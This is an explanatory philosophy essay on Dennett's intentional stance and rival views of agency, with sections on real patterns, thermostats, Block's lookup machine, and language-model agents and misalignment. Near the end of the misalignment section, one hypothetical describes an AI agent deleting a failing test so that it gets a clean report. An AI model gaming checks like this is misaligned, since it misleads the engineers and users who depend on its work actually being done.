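# The Intentional Stance and the Agency of AI Systems, Corporations and People

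## Physical, design and intentional descriptions of the same system

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe and want given its situation, then expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named the strategy and defended it for decades. People constantly use it on one another without noticing. They also use it on dogs, governments, companies and software, which is controversial. Some philosophers hold that a company or a computer program really can have goals, while others consider such talk a convenient figure of speech.

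Agency here means acting on goals and beliefs. Whether an agent is conscious and whether it deserves moral consideration are separate questions.

A belief is a state that represents how things are, rightly or wrongly, and a desire is one that represents a state of affairs to be brought about. Together they often let us predict behavior, though neither is enough alone. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another. The mouse believes that the cat is on the left and the cheese is on the right, and it wants to get the cheese and avoid the cat, so we can predict, without knowing anything about its brain, that it will go right.

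### Three ways to predict a chess move

Dennett's main example was a chess-playing computer. Suppose a human player has left a knight where the program could capture it, but the knight is bait, and the program would lose a rook a few moves after taking it. There are three quite different ways to predict whether the program will take the knight.

One way to predict a chess computer's move is to start from its circuits. The predictor records the machine's physical state when the opponent's move comes in, then uses the laws of physics to trace the effects through the hardware until a move comes out. This is the physical stance, and it makes no reference to chess. It would give the right answer in principle, but Dennett called the attempt "a pointless and herculean labor" because the number of physical variables would overwhelm any calculator. The physical stance is useful for explaining breakdowns.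 A machine with flood water in it will not play chess, and nobody could learn that from reading its program. People do take the physical stance towards computers in easy cases like this one, where a single obvious physical fact decides the matter.

The predictor can also start from the code. In this approach, called the design stance, the predictor ignores what the system is made of, assumes that each part does its job, and works out what follows. For the chess program, that means following the instructions, by hand or by running a copy on another machine, until they produce a move. The predictor can describe the design at different levels of detail, treating the parts as transistors and switches, as multipliers and dividers, or as whole routines that generate strategies and test their consequences.

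Predicting a system's behavior from the design stance can take very little effort. As Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers*, almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. But the prediction holds only while the clock works as designed. If it were pumped full of liquid helium, predicting its behavior would require physics. Dennett also thought, as early as 1971, that the best chess programs had become too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance.

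The intentional stance predicts the program's move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. The predictor asks which move would be most rational given the program's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the position on the board and any other information it has, and doesn't need to know the circuits or the code. In this case, the predictor reasons that the program can see the line of play that would lose it a rook and wants to keep the rook, so it will leave the knight alone. A decent club player can work this out in a minute. Dennett calls something an intentional system if the stance yields many useful predictions of its behaviour.

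Predictions from the design and intentional stances can fail because they rest on assumptions. The design stance assumes that the machine works as designed, and the intentional stance also assumes that the design is good, so that the program will find the best move. If the programmer let the program look only three moves ahead and the trap takes five, the program will take the knight. A predictor who learns of this limit can correct the forecast without giving up the intentional stance, by treating the program as a player who wants to win but cannot see very far ahead. A bug is a more serious problem. If an error in the code makes the program push a pawn whenever its clock shows a certain second, reasoning about what a good player would do will not reveal it.

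Dennett listed other ways the forecast can fail. The predictor may be wrong about the program's knowledge or goals, several moves may be equally good, or the predictor may be too weak a player to find the best move. That last difficulty was one among several in 1971, but it is the ordinary case now that chess programs beat every human. The weaker player can still make coarser forecasts, for example that the program will not give up a rook for nothing and will probably win. The player could in principle work out the exact move from the code, but would have to do all the computing.

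Dennett treated the choice between the stances as a practical one. The same person can take the intentional stance when she plays against the program, the design stance when she tries to improve it and the physical stance when she repairs the machine, all without contradicting herself. Someone who refuses to take the intentional stance towards the machine makes no logical error, but he loses more games.

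This also applies to people. A doctor can predict how a patient will respond to an anaesthetic without considering what the patient wants. Usually, though, people assume that others are rational and are slow to give up that assumption. Dennett observed that when a prediction about someone fails, people first revise their guess about what he knew (he must not have heard, he must not speak English) or how much he cared, and only much later question whether he is rational at all. They do give up the assumption in extreme cases, such as Dennett's example of an asylum attendant whose patient compulsively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. The attendant has learned how the patient responds and uses this to manage the patient, much as one operates a machine.

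### Agentive and non-agentive description

Explanations that people give after the event divide in the same way. Those from the intentional stance are agentive, meaning that they attribute behaviour to the system's own goals and beliefs. Physical and design explanations are non-agentive, because they cite mechanism, rule, design fault or circumstance without attributing goals to the system.

The words "of its own" matter because descriptions from the design stance also include purposes. In *Intentionality*, a short encyclopedia entry, Dennett and the philosopher John Haugeland (1987) described a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. Somebody ships it to Panama, where it is used to accept a local coin of the same weight, size and metal. Accepting an American quarter is now a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed, because the purpose belonged to the owners all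 along. Many people feel that the chess program is in the same position. On their view, some of its internal states are about the board, and it has the goal of beating its opponent, only because of the purposes of the people who built it. Dennett and Haugeland called this line of thought persuasive but not really an argument.

Here are both idioms, applied to a program, a firm and a person.

| | Agentive | Non-agentive |
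|---|---|---|
| Chess program | The program left the knight alone because it wanted to keep its rook. | The program left the knight alone because its search gave the capture a low score. |
| Firm | The airline dropped the route because it wanted to starve a rival's hub of passengers. | The airline dropped the route because its planning rules cut any route that flies half empty for two seasons. |
| Person | Anna missed the meeting because she wanted to avoid the vote. | Anna missed the meeting because her train broke down. |

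The two explanations of Anna's absence compete. If she was on a train that broke down, the breakdown kept her from the vote, even if she also wished to avoid it. The two explanations of the program's behavior need not compete, because wanting to keep the rook may simply consist in assigning the low score. The airline is a harder case because whoever wrote the planning rule may have had the rival in mind. So a true explanation in terms of mechanism or rules does not by itself refute an explanation in terms of goals.

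The two kinds of description support different predictions. If Anna missed the meeting to avoid the vote, we would expect her to find another reason to miss the next one, but if the train kept her away, we would expect her to attend. Similarly, an airline that wants to hurt a rival may drop a route even when its flights are full, which an airline following the planning rule would never do.

### "Intentional" does not mean "on purpose"

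In everyday English, an intentional act is one that somebody means to do. Philosophers use "intentionality" more broadly, for the power of a state or sign to be about something. Dennett wrote the word with a capital I in 1971 to distinguish the two senses. In Dennett and Haugeland's example, a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The German philosopher Franz Brentano revived the term in 1874, and it comes from a Latin verb for aiming or stretching towards something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* lists beliefs, hopes, judgments, love and hatred among the states that have it. Intentions have it too, but Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, called them examples of intentionality "and nothing more". Maps also have it, as does a car's fuel gauge, whose needle is about the petrol in the tank.

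Beliefs are so useful for prediction because of two odd features of aboutness. First, a belief or desire can be about something that does not exist. A child who believes in Santa Claus will put out a glass of milk for him, and nobody could predict the milk from an inventory of what is actually in the house. Second, it matters how the believer thinks of the thing. Dennett and Haugeland imagined a man called Jones who, unknown to his acquaintances, is the Mad Strangler. Anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, whatever she believes about him. But she can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is harmless, and whether she opens the door to him depends on what she believes.

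Taking the intentional stance towards a program therefore does not imply that the program deliberates or has experiences. Dennett explicitly set aside what the machine is made of, whether it is conscious and whether it is a moral agent. He thought readers who objected to the word "belief" could substitute "belief-analogue", since the predictions would be the same. He did insist that the information be available for use. A man who owns an encyclopedia in a language he cannot read possesses its information only in a sense too weak to help anyone predict what he will do.

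### Language models, AI agents and misalignment

A language model is a neural network that its developers train to continue text, and usually train further to follow instructions. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers that training adjusts, whereas an older chess program depended on rules that somebody wrote. The design stance is therefore harder to take towards a language model, because an engineer who reads its code learns how the network combines its numbers and how training changed them, but not how it will answer a given question.

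The AI industry uses "AI agent" for a language model that is given tools, such as a web browser or the ability to edit files, and runs through many steps of a task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. Because this definition already refers to goals, it is not evidence that the products have any. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical critique of the field's vocabulary, distinguishes a technical meaning of "agent" from a richer one. In the technical sense, an agent can be as little as a program that maps inputs to outputs, perhaps in a loop and perhaps with a reward signal. Economists use the word for almost any actor. The critique grants that the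 technical sense has a long and respectable history in computer science. However, a reader who sees "agent" on a product page is likely to understand it in the richer sense, and the name alone does not show whether the product has agency.

"Misalignment" is similarly ambiguous. It means a mismatch between what an AI system does or aims at and what its makers or users intended. A system can be called misaligned because it does the wrong thing, which does not imply that it has aims, or because it aims at the wrong thing, which is an agentive description. The Singapore document covers both when it defines alignment as making AI meet intended "behaviour, goals, and values", and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* likewise observes that a "misaligned" system is one that exhibits unintended behaviour. The word alone does not specify whether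 a wrong goal produced that behaviour.

### What remains open

This vocabulary does not determine when it is correct to describe a system as an agent. Dennett's answer was that an agent is whatever the intentional stance predicts well. His critics base the answer instead on what is inside the system, or on the people who describe it as an agent. Correctness may also come in degrees, so that a chess program might have a little agency, a firm more, and a person more still, though perhaps less than people tend to think.

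The choice of description affects what engineers should expect from a system and how they should fix it. Suppose an AI agent assigned to repair some software deletes a test that the software keeps failing. If its goal was a clean test report rather than working software, engineers who block the deletion should expect it to try another way of getting a clean report, and they have to change the goal. If it would not delete the test again in ten further attempts, there may be no goal to correct, and the problem is that the system is erratic. It is also possible that one team wrote the instructions, another chose the tests, a third rewarded speed, and nobody wanted the test deleted. In that case, the engineers could replace the model and the next one might do the same.

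## Dennett's view that an agent is whatever the intentional stance predicts well

Dennett thought in 1981 that whether a man believes there is milk in the fridge is an objective matter, but that an observer can detect the belief only by taking the intentional stance, and can confirm it only by seeing how well the stance predicts what the man does. He thought each of the two views philosophers have tended to hold about belief was half right. Some treat having a belief like having a virus, as a fact about what is going on inside the man that a good enough brain scientist could find. Others treat it like having style or talent, which depends partly on who is judging.

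In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategy for predicting it, and he added that such a system need not really have beliefs and desires. By 1981 he had dropped that reservation and claimed that anything that can be predicted reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. He reprinted the argument in his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987) and kept to it. Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) quotes the version in Dennett's *Intentional Systems Theory* (2009), where anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system.

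### Working out what a system believes and wants

A predictor who could pick any beliefs and desires she liked could make them fit anything. Dennett's recipe limits her to the ones that the system ought to have:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
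4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

Dennett's rule of thumb for beliefs is to credit the system with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Someone in a lecture room could easily learn the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but the predictor should not assume that she knows it unless she cares about it. But if a man watched somebody load a gun, hardly anyone will accept that he didn't know it was loaded.

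This rule attributes slightly too many beliefs to people, because they forget things, and it attributes no false ones. False beliefs need a separate explanation, and Dennett thought that every one of them grows out of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next barstool still correctly believes that he is sitting in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away and that he seems to see a snake. Dennett doubted that anyone could count beliefs, but guessed that the rule would cover more than ninety percent of them. Even if the ancient philosopher Democritus was wrong about all of physics, he was right about which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals.

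To work out a system's desires, the predictor starts with basic ones, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the system believes is a good means to them. Language makes much more specific desires possible. Nobody could tell from a man's behaviour alone that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, but he can say so. Speech can also make a desire look more exact than it was, as when a customer asks for baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Dennett concluded that we should be careful about picturing beliefs and desires as sentences stored in the head, since their precision may come from the words.

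The predictor begins by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate when it falls short, but she can lower it only so far. Dennett pointed out in 1971 that each lapse she allows for makes the forecasts more cumbersome, because she can no longer count on beliefs, desires and actions fitting together. Eventually, like the asylum attendant, she ends up back in the design stance.

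This procedure is circular. Standing under a tree suggests that a man believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and the evidence that he wants to stay dry is that he shelters when he believes it is raining. Dennett accepted the circularity and looked for an independent place to start. He imagined landing on a planet full of unfamiliar moving things that multiply and decay. If they evolved by natural selection, they must respond sensibly to at least the common events in their surroundings. An explorer can therefore find out what harms them and what they need, assign goals on that basis, and only then assign beliefs. For a chess program, the predictor can get the goals from the rules of the game. If a system has neither an evolutionary history nor an obvious purpose, the predictor has much less evidence about its goals.

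### Why predictive success might be enough

The intentional stance often gives only coarse predictions. It can't predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but it may make it nearly certain that he will side with the unions against his party. In a typical chess position, it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. Dennett regarded this coarseness as a strength because it lets people chain predictions together. Suppose the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB. Although this would be unprecedented, anyone could predict that the President would meet the Cabinet and relieve him of his duties, reporters would write stories about it, editors would comment on the stories, and readers would write letters about the comments. No conceivable extension of physics or biology would make it practical to calculate these events.

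A method of prediction has to work, however many people follow it. Astrology has rules for turning a date of birth into a forecast, and if they worked on some people, Dennett would call those people "astrological systems". As far as anyone knows, there are none. The intentional stance works at least a little on a great many things. It helps people design traps for mammals, and it predicts that a clam will stay shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed. It also helps a gardener in a place with late spring storms, who can choose apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once used it to explain to Dennett how to protect a water pump from lightning, saying that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking the second best.

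Dennett admitted that these cases were a motley collection, ranging from serious attributions of belief to figures of speech. He refused to separate real believers from things that we only treat as if they believed, because he thought that the sorting would either never end or end in an arbitrary decision. He wrote that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. To believe some particular thing is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), a summary of the book, extends this to any system, "whatever its innards". That claim is open to the philosopher Ned Block's objection that a machine could give all the right answers by looking them up.

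The case for this view depends on distinguishing two claims. The first is that people's behaviour follows the pattern we describe in terms of belief and desire, which Dennett considered beyond serious doubt. The second is that something in the brain matches that pattern piece by piece, with an inner state for each belief and a part of that state for each part of the sentence that expresses it. Dennett thought some version of this second claim was probably true, because he could not see how else a finite brain could cope with endless new situations. But it might be false, and if it were, nobody would conclude that people had never believed there was milk in the fridge. So having beliefs can't consist in having such brain states.

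That argument works against a particular theory of the brain, but it doesn't show that nothing inside matters. It also leaves open why the stance works. Dennett's easy answer was that evolution designed people to believe and want roughly what they ought to, as engineers designed the thermostat. He called this answer true but uninformative, and said nobody could yet answer the hard question of how the machinery does it. In 1971 he was willing to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. The same prediction would hold for Martians who could talk to us, so we can't learn from its success how a mathematician's brain is built. He compared explaining behaviour by beliefs to taking out a loan of intelligence, which a finished psychology would have to repay by describing mechanisms that need no intelligence of their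 own.

### The lectern

If an agent is anything whose behaviour we can predict by taking the intentional stance, perhaps everything is an agent. Dennett raised this problem himself, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking as an example. If we assume that the lectern is fully rational, believes that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, we will predict that it stays put, which is exactly what it does.

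Dennett's answer was that the intentional stance adds nothing in the lectern's case. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. When we apply the stance to people, animals and chess computers, we learn something new, which we often could not find out by any other practical method.

This answer seems to make agency depend on how clever the predictor is, which is a problem. A householder may find it useful to think of a thermostat as wanting the room warmer, while an engineer who understands the device has no need to. The thermostat would then be an agent for the householder but not for the engineer. Dennett's 1971 definition more or less led to that conclusion, and by 1981 he wanted to avoid it. He conceded that people can choose whether to take the stance, but insisted that how well it would work if they did is a perfectly objective fact.

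### The Martians who know all the physics

The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed the point by imagining Martians so intelligent that human beings are to them as thermostats are to engineers. They need neither the intentional nor the design stance. They see Wall Street as clouds of subatomic particles and can calculate days in advance which ink marks will appear on the paper tape that records the closing Dow Jones average. If being a believer just means that observers need the intentional stance to predict one's behavior, then for the Martians there are no believers on Earth.

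Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. He could have placed the order with indefinitely many other movements or words, and the market would have done the same afterwards. If the Martians don't see that, they have failed to understand what they predicted. Dennett compared them to someone who has looked at one spark plug and does not realize that various other devices would fit the same socket and run the engine just as well.

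A defender of the Martians could answer that they can calculate those cases too, by rerunning the physics for every way of placing the order and finding that the market comes out the same. But they would have to know which runs belong together. Almost every physical feature that a phone call and a scribbled note have in common is also found in countless events that buy no shares. The two belong together because both are orders for 500 shares, and a Martian who has noticed that is already using the concepts of the intentional stance.

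Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human being. Both overhear Mrs. Gardner on the telephone with her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. Both observers predict that a car will stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian has to trace every turn of the car, including the braking at a junction that avoids a collision. The human being makes the same prediction without knowing any of these details, which must look like magic to the Martian.

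Dennett admitted that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who enters a contest already treats his opponent as somebody with beliefs and a wish to win. He thought the flaw showed that beings who observe, predict and communicate cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves. So even if the Martians overlook the pattern in us, they must have the concepts needed to see it.

### Real patterns and data compression

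The reply to the Martians depends on the idea that a pattern can exist whether or not anyone notices it. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to make this idea precise with pictures made of dots. Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row as ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which makes five black bars, but it got some of the dots wrong. The bars are almost perfect in one picture, visible through a good deal of speckle in others, and impossible to see in the worst one.

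Dennett tests for a pattern by asking how briefly someone could describe the picture to a person who has to reproduce it. The crudest description lists the colour of every dot in order. This takes 900 bits, each a single yes or no. Such a list, called a bit map, works for any picture, including pure static. If the picture has bars, it is usually shorter to give the rule ("ten black, ten white") and then list the dots that break it. Dennett adopted the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition, in which a series is random if nothing much shorter than the series itself will specify it. A pattern is then real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map.

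It takes about ten bits to pick out one dot among 900. If nine dots are wrong, listing the exceptions takes about 90 bits, and the whole message is far shorter than the 900 bits needed to record every dot separately. If more than about 90 dots are wrong, listing them one by one no longer makes the message shorter. But a cleverer code can use the fact that each dot is still more likely than not to fit the bars. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the best code needs on average about 730 bits plus the rule, so there is still a pattern. If half are wrong, no code is shorter than 900 bits on average, so there is no pattern left. Dennett's test allows for the cleverer code because it requires only that a shorter description exist, whether or not anybody has thought of it.

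A pattern can be objective and yet visible only to some observers. If someone converted a speckled picture of bars into a string of digits in base sixteen, people would not see the bars, though the string would contain the same information. Creatures with other senses might notice patterns that we miss. What an observer knows also matters. Chess experts can accurately remember a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random.

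People often don't need an exact copy of the picture, either, and can describe it as bars with 25% noise. To show that such a rough description captures something real, Dennett imagined two men betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works much harder on each forecast. Both men get rich, though Brown may feel that his pattern is the real one. Jones may even get richer, because he has time to make more bets. Engineers make the same choice as Jones when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

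Dennett used the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to show how we can go from describing dots to attributing beliefs. The game is played on a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is; if three are on, it will be on; otherwise it will be off. These rules are the whole physics of this world, and anyone who applies them can predict the future of any arrangement perfectly.

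Larger shapes soon appear. A "glider" of five cells travels diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can consume a glider in four ticks. Someone who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict a good deal without computing individual cells, although stray debris will sometimes make the prediction wrong. Such parts could in principle form a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. One estimate is that this computer, with the means to copy itself, would take about ten trillion cells and need a screen about three kilometres across to show them all. An observer who realized that the pattern on the screen was a chess player could predict its next move by working out a good one, instead of computing trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

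This puts us in the position of the Martians. We know all the physics of the Life world and can see everything in it, but we would still miss the chess player if we only computed the state of each cell. By contrast, the shortest description of the lectern's behaviour is that it stays where it is, so attributing beliefs and desires to it only makes the description longer.

One difficulty is that the observer has to decide which clusters of cells count as which chess moves, and with enough ingenuity somebody might read a game of chess into almost anything. Millhouse (2021) proposed a stricter test, under which a system really has a pattern if a short computer program can translate its physical states into that pattern. He thought Dennett's own version left it unclear how much of a realist Dennett was.

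### Between realism and instrumentalism

Realists about beliefs hold that beliefs really exist, while instrumentalists hold that talk of them is only a useful device for making predictions. Dennett wanted a position in between and compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a point, not a piece of matter, but engineers can't do without it. Other points can be defined just as precisely but don't deserve the same respect, because they are useless. Dennett's example was his "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere that encloses all the socks he ever lost.

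Jerry Fodor, the leading realist of the time, thought that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought". On his account, the untidy pattern in people's behaviour comes from a tidy inner process blurred by slips and distractions, much as the program printed clean bars and then spoiled them. Dennett showed that similar pictures can arise in nearly the opposite way. He began with blurry bands of dots and repeatedly recoloured small groups of neighbouring dots to match their majority, until fairly sharp bars appeared that had never been in the program. Many small processes in the brain might likewise add up to behaviour that makes rational sense, just as the shape of a bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics although they are not written down anywhere in the bird.

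Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a better pattern and make talk of beliefs obsolete. Dennett agreed that a description closer to the neurons would predict more, but he doubted it would be worth the work, and he offered to discuss odds with anyone who wanted to bet on a replacement. Richard Rorty suspected that the intentional stance might succeed only in the sense that its users agree it does. Dennett answered that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns of astrology, only by selling them to others. He declined to call himself a realist or an instrumentalist because he found his view clearer than either label.

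### Two interpreters who disagree about Ella

The view has its most surprising consequence when two interpretations work equally well. Brown and Jones both try to predict what a woman called Ella will do. Each has a scheme of her beliefs and desires, the schemes broadly agree, and both men do far better than chance. When their predictions differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, with no pattern that either could use to improve his scheme. In one case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not.

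Dennett argued that even if Ella does kill herself, it need not follow that Brown had understood her and Jones had not. Jones can dismiss his failed prediction as noise, just as Brown did when he expected her to order the steak and she had the lobster. Examining her brain in the last few seconds would no doubt have favoured Brown, but that would mean giving up the intentional stance for the design or the physical stance, and both men had agreed from the start to ignore such details. Over the long run the two schemes predict equally well, and according to Dennett there may be no further fact about which gives Ella's real beliefs.

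Dennett thought some interpretations were better than others. If Jones has to claim that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates and so did not think the gun was loaded, and then has to invent a fantasy to explain her mistake, his interpretation is simply wrong.

The philosopher Donald Davidson, who agreed with Dennett about much of this, thought such rival interpretations were harmless. He compared them to reporting the same temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett called the analogy flawed because rival interpretations of one person can lead to substantially different predictions, as Brown's and Jones's do about whether Ella will kill herself.

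It's hard to say how often this could happen. Dennett described no actual person with two equally good and conflicting interpretations. In 1981 he called the danger of radically different interpretations practically negligible for human beings, and borrowed a comparison with codebreaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated decodings will both make sense. Dennett did think a milder uncertainty was common. When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, the rules of the recipe give no stable answer, and he held that there is no fact about exactly what they believe. A realist like Fodor would say that there is a fact in these cases too, and that we cannot find it by using the intentional stance.

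### How a thermostat could come to have beliefs about a room

McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, had already argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that ascribing beliefs to very simple machines is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what we know about a machine's state. His example is a thermostat. As summarized on a programmer's blog, gigasquid's *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), it has three beliefs, that the room is too hot, that it is too cold and that it is OK, and one goal, that it should be OK. In his *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983), McCarthy planned to make the thermostat more and more elaborate until it is hard to describe what we know about it without mental terms.

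Dennett had carried out such a construction in 1981. He began by asking whether the simple thermostat's beliefs are about a room at all. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment. Strictly, we can say only that it "believes" something is too much one way or the other. Its belief is about a particular boiler only because someone connected the thermostat to that boiler.

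Dennett then imagined giving the device an eye that can recognize shivering people and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. It also gets some geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. It chooses and buys its own fuel and checks the weather stripping. With each addition, it can reach the same conclusion from more kinds of evidence and use it for more purposes. Each addition also makes the device harder to use for anything else. Nobody could install it on a train and have it work, since it would notice that something was wrong. Eventually the only practical way to interpret its inner states is as beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in.

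The more connections a system has to the world, the harder it is to replace the ascription of beliefs to it. A simple thermostat would work the same way if we moved it from a living room to a water tank. Human beings are at the other extreme. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that what people there call water has a different chemical make-up. A person secretly moved there would never notice, but she would if the copy were much less exact.

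This also answers the complaint that a test based on prediction must be shallow. The test is only about behaviour, but a thing can't pass it in such a wide range of circumstances without being very complicated inside. And Dennett thought that we find out which inner states are representations by seeing what they do in a system whose behaviour the stance already predicts.

The enriched thermostat bears on a friendly amendment that the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, which is that a system's goals should unify behaviour that its mechanisms do not. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and a physiologist studying the mechanisms would probably find nothing that all these episodes share and that other behaviour lacks. The episodes belong together because the animal is after food in all of them. In the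 ordinary thermostat, one mechanism connects the temperature to the switch, so an engineer can see what its actions have in common without mentioning what it wants. On this test the ordinary thermostat is a much weaker case than Dennett's friendly treatment suggests, though the enriched version would do better.

### From simple creatures to people, without a boundary

In *Kinds of Minds* (1996) Dennett described a similar progression among living things, according to how they come by good behaviour:

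- **Darwinian creatures** have fixed responses. If a response is bad, the creature dies, and natural selection improves only the next generations.
- **Skinnerian creatures**, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out different actions and repeat the ones that pay off. They can learn within a lifetime, provided that the first mistake isn't fatal.
- **Popperian creatures**, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, try out actions in their heads first. A bad idea can then fail without killing the creature that had it.
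- **Gregorian creatures**, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools for thinking that others have made, above all words.

Each kind keeps the abilities of the ones before it, so a person is all four at once. Dennett meant the scheme as a simplification, and real animals may fall between the steps, but it shows why the intentional stance predicts some creatures better than others. A creature with fixed responses will act sensibly only in the situations for which selection prepared its ancestors, but one that can test actions in its head may act sensibly in a situation that neither it nor its ancestors ever met. The design stance is of little use there without a detailed account of the creature's brain.

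Dennett put the thermostat at the bottom of the range of intentional systems, as about the most degenerate case worth considering. The lectern falls outside that range. He said the stance works at least a little on lightning and apple trees, but did not say whether they count as intentional systems. He wrote that there is "no magic moment" between the thermostat and a human being at which a system starts to have a real representation of the world. A simple thermostat has a minimal representation, a fancier thermostat has a more demanding one, a household robot has one more demanding still, and so on up to people.

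Dennett thought that no sharp boundary between believers and other systems was needed. We can ask how much of a system's behaviour the stance lets us predict, how much effort it saves and how easily we could reinterpret the system's states as being about something else. Once we have those answers, on his account, there is nothing more to find out about whether it is really a believer. Someone who must make a yes-or-no decision, such as a judge, may still have to draw a line, but would choose it for practical reasons. Dennett considered the difference between thermostats and people to be one of degree, but so large that understanding how a thermostat works inside helps very little in understanding a person.

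## The view that agency depends on what is inside the system

Dennett's critics hold that two systems could behave alike in every situation even if only one of them was thinking. If they are right, agency requires more than good prediction, and we have to look at how a system produces its behaviour. Ned Block gave the best-known argument for this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He called his position psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being clever.

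### A machine that looks up its replies

Block started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought human judges were too easily fooled. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. If someone typed that her father was afraid of everybody, it displayed a question about what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

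So Block gave his opponents a better definition that didn't depend on a judge. On this definition, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He chose the word "capacity" because someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid could still reply sensibly in the relevant sense.

He then described a machine that meets the definition. A typist can produce only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour. Some of those strings read as conversations in which at least one party makes sense. A large, clever and well-funded team could in principle list all of these conversations, perhaps giving the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give, so that the machine seems to have one personality. The machine stores the list. When somebody types a sentence, it finds the strings that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its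 second sentence. When the person answers, it finds the strings that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them.

This machine will talk sensibly for an hour whatever anyone types, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance, for exactly that conversation. Block compared it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones looks like a genius until we find out how he chooses his moves. Block held that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without any programmers, because its processing would be just as elementary.

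Block accepted that a thinker's mind could work differently from a person's. He imagined Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to follow quite different engineering principles, and he thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He wanted to exclude only a very simple process that works over an enormous memory, and he admitted that he could not say what richer processing thought requires.

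The same trick would work for a robot. If its eyes deliver pictures made of dots, it can receive only a finite number of picture sequences in a given time, and the programmers could list a response to each. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes a version in which a computer with a huge set of spreadsheets replaces somebody's brain. The computer looks up the signals from the body's senses in one column and finds the signals to send to the muscles in the next. Another column gives the number of the spreadsheet to open next, so the response can depend on what has happened before. The body behaves just as it would with its original brain.

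Block's argument is compatible with Dennett's method for working out beliefs and desires, since anyone who attributed Aunt Bertha's opinions to the machine would predict the general direction of its replies quite well. Block denies that the success of those predictions shows that the machine really has the opinions. His example also counts against Dennett's claim that only something very complicated inside could pass such a wide test of behaviour, because the machine is enormous but works in a simple way.

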